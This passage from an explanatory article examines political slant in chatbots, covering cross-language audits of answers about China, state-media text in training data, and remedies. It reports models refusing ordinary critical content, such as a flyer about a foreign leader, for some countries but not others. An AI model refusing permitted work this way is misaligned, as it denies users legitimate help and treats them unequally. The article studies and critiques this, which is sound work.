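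DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap between the languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China 59% of the time. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers within the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's were the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

*Cross-National Audit* left out questions that a model had refused in either language. This removed 24% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the comparison of Chinese and English. In the comparison of countries, it removed 34% for DeepSeek V4 Pro but under 3% for GPT-5.5. For models that often refuse, the results cover only the questions they answered, which may be the less sensitive ones.

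Newer models also completed more of the state's phrases from memory, but changes in the test may account for part of the increase. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write replies up to four times as long. Because the scoring used the best match anywhere in the reply, longer replies had more chances to match. These changes do not affect the comparison within each model, and each model still completed state phrases better than ordinary web text.

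### Influence without a plan

Osmonbekov points out that neither study shows that a government deliberately manipulated these companies' models. The training-data researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments having tried. The newest collection of web pages in the dataset they searched is from January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, so Chinese officials can hardly have written much of that text with chatbots in mind. They wrote it for Chinese readers, and AI companies collected it because it was free and plentiful.

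Governments now know that they can influence chatbots through the text they publish. State media seldom charges readers, while many independent newspapers have put their articles behind paywalls or are suing AI companies for using them. If independent publishers withdraw their text and governments keep giving theirs away, state media's share of training data could grow even without a deliberate campaign.

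The lack of a plan also limits what the sovereignty argument can justify. China's government asks foreign companies to respect its laws in China, but no Chinese law requires an American model to refuse to write a flyer for someone in Brisbane. A company could therefore remove such refusals without defying that government.

### Different remedies

A company can find unjustified refusals by sending the same request about many leaders and comparing the results, as the Oversight Board did. It can then correct them in post-training with examples in which the model treats similar requests alike. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a model can treat countries alike and still refuse dangerous requests. It refused critical material at almost the same rate for both groups of countries, and it refused over 97% of requests about violence. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which wrote all the flyers and limericks,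 refused only 72% and 73% of the requests about violence.

A company could achieve equal treatment by making its chatbot refuse to criticise anyone, so it would have to check the total number of refusals as well as the gap between countries.

Training data is harder to correct. A developer can search for text that closely matches known state articles, wherever it appears, and remove it. That would eliminate up to a quarter of the Chinese documents on some political subjects, and it would not restore the criticism that censors had deleted. The developer could address that gap by adding independent writing in Chinese, for example from Taiwan or from journalists in exile, but would then have to decide which sources deserved more weight.

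The notices that the Board recommends would help users who meet a refusal, but to disclose a slant, a company first has to detect it by asking the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers. Waight and colleagues warn that a company could hide the differences by translating every question into English behind the scenes, which would leave the influence in the training data. Answers that match across languages can also be equally slanted, so a company that checked only for consistency would find little wrong with DeepSeek V4 Pro.
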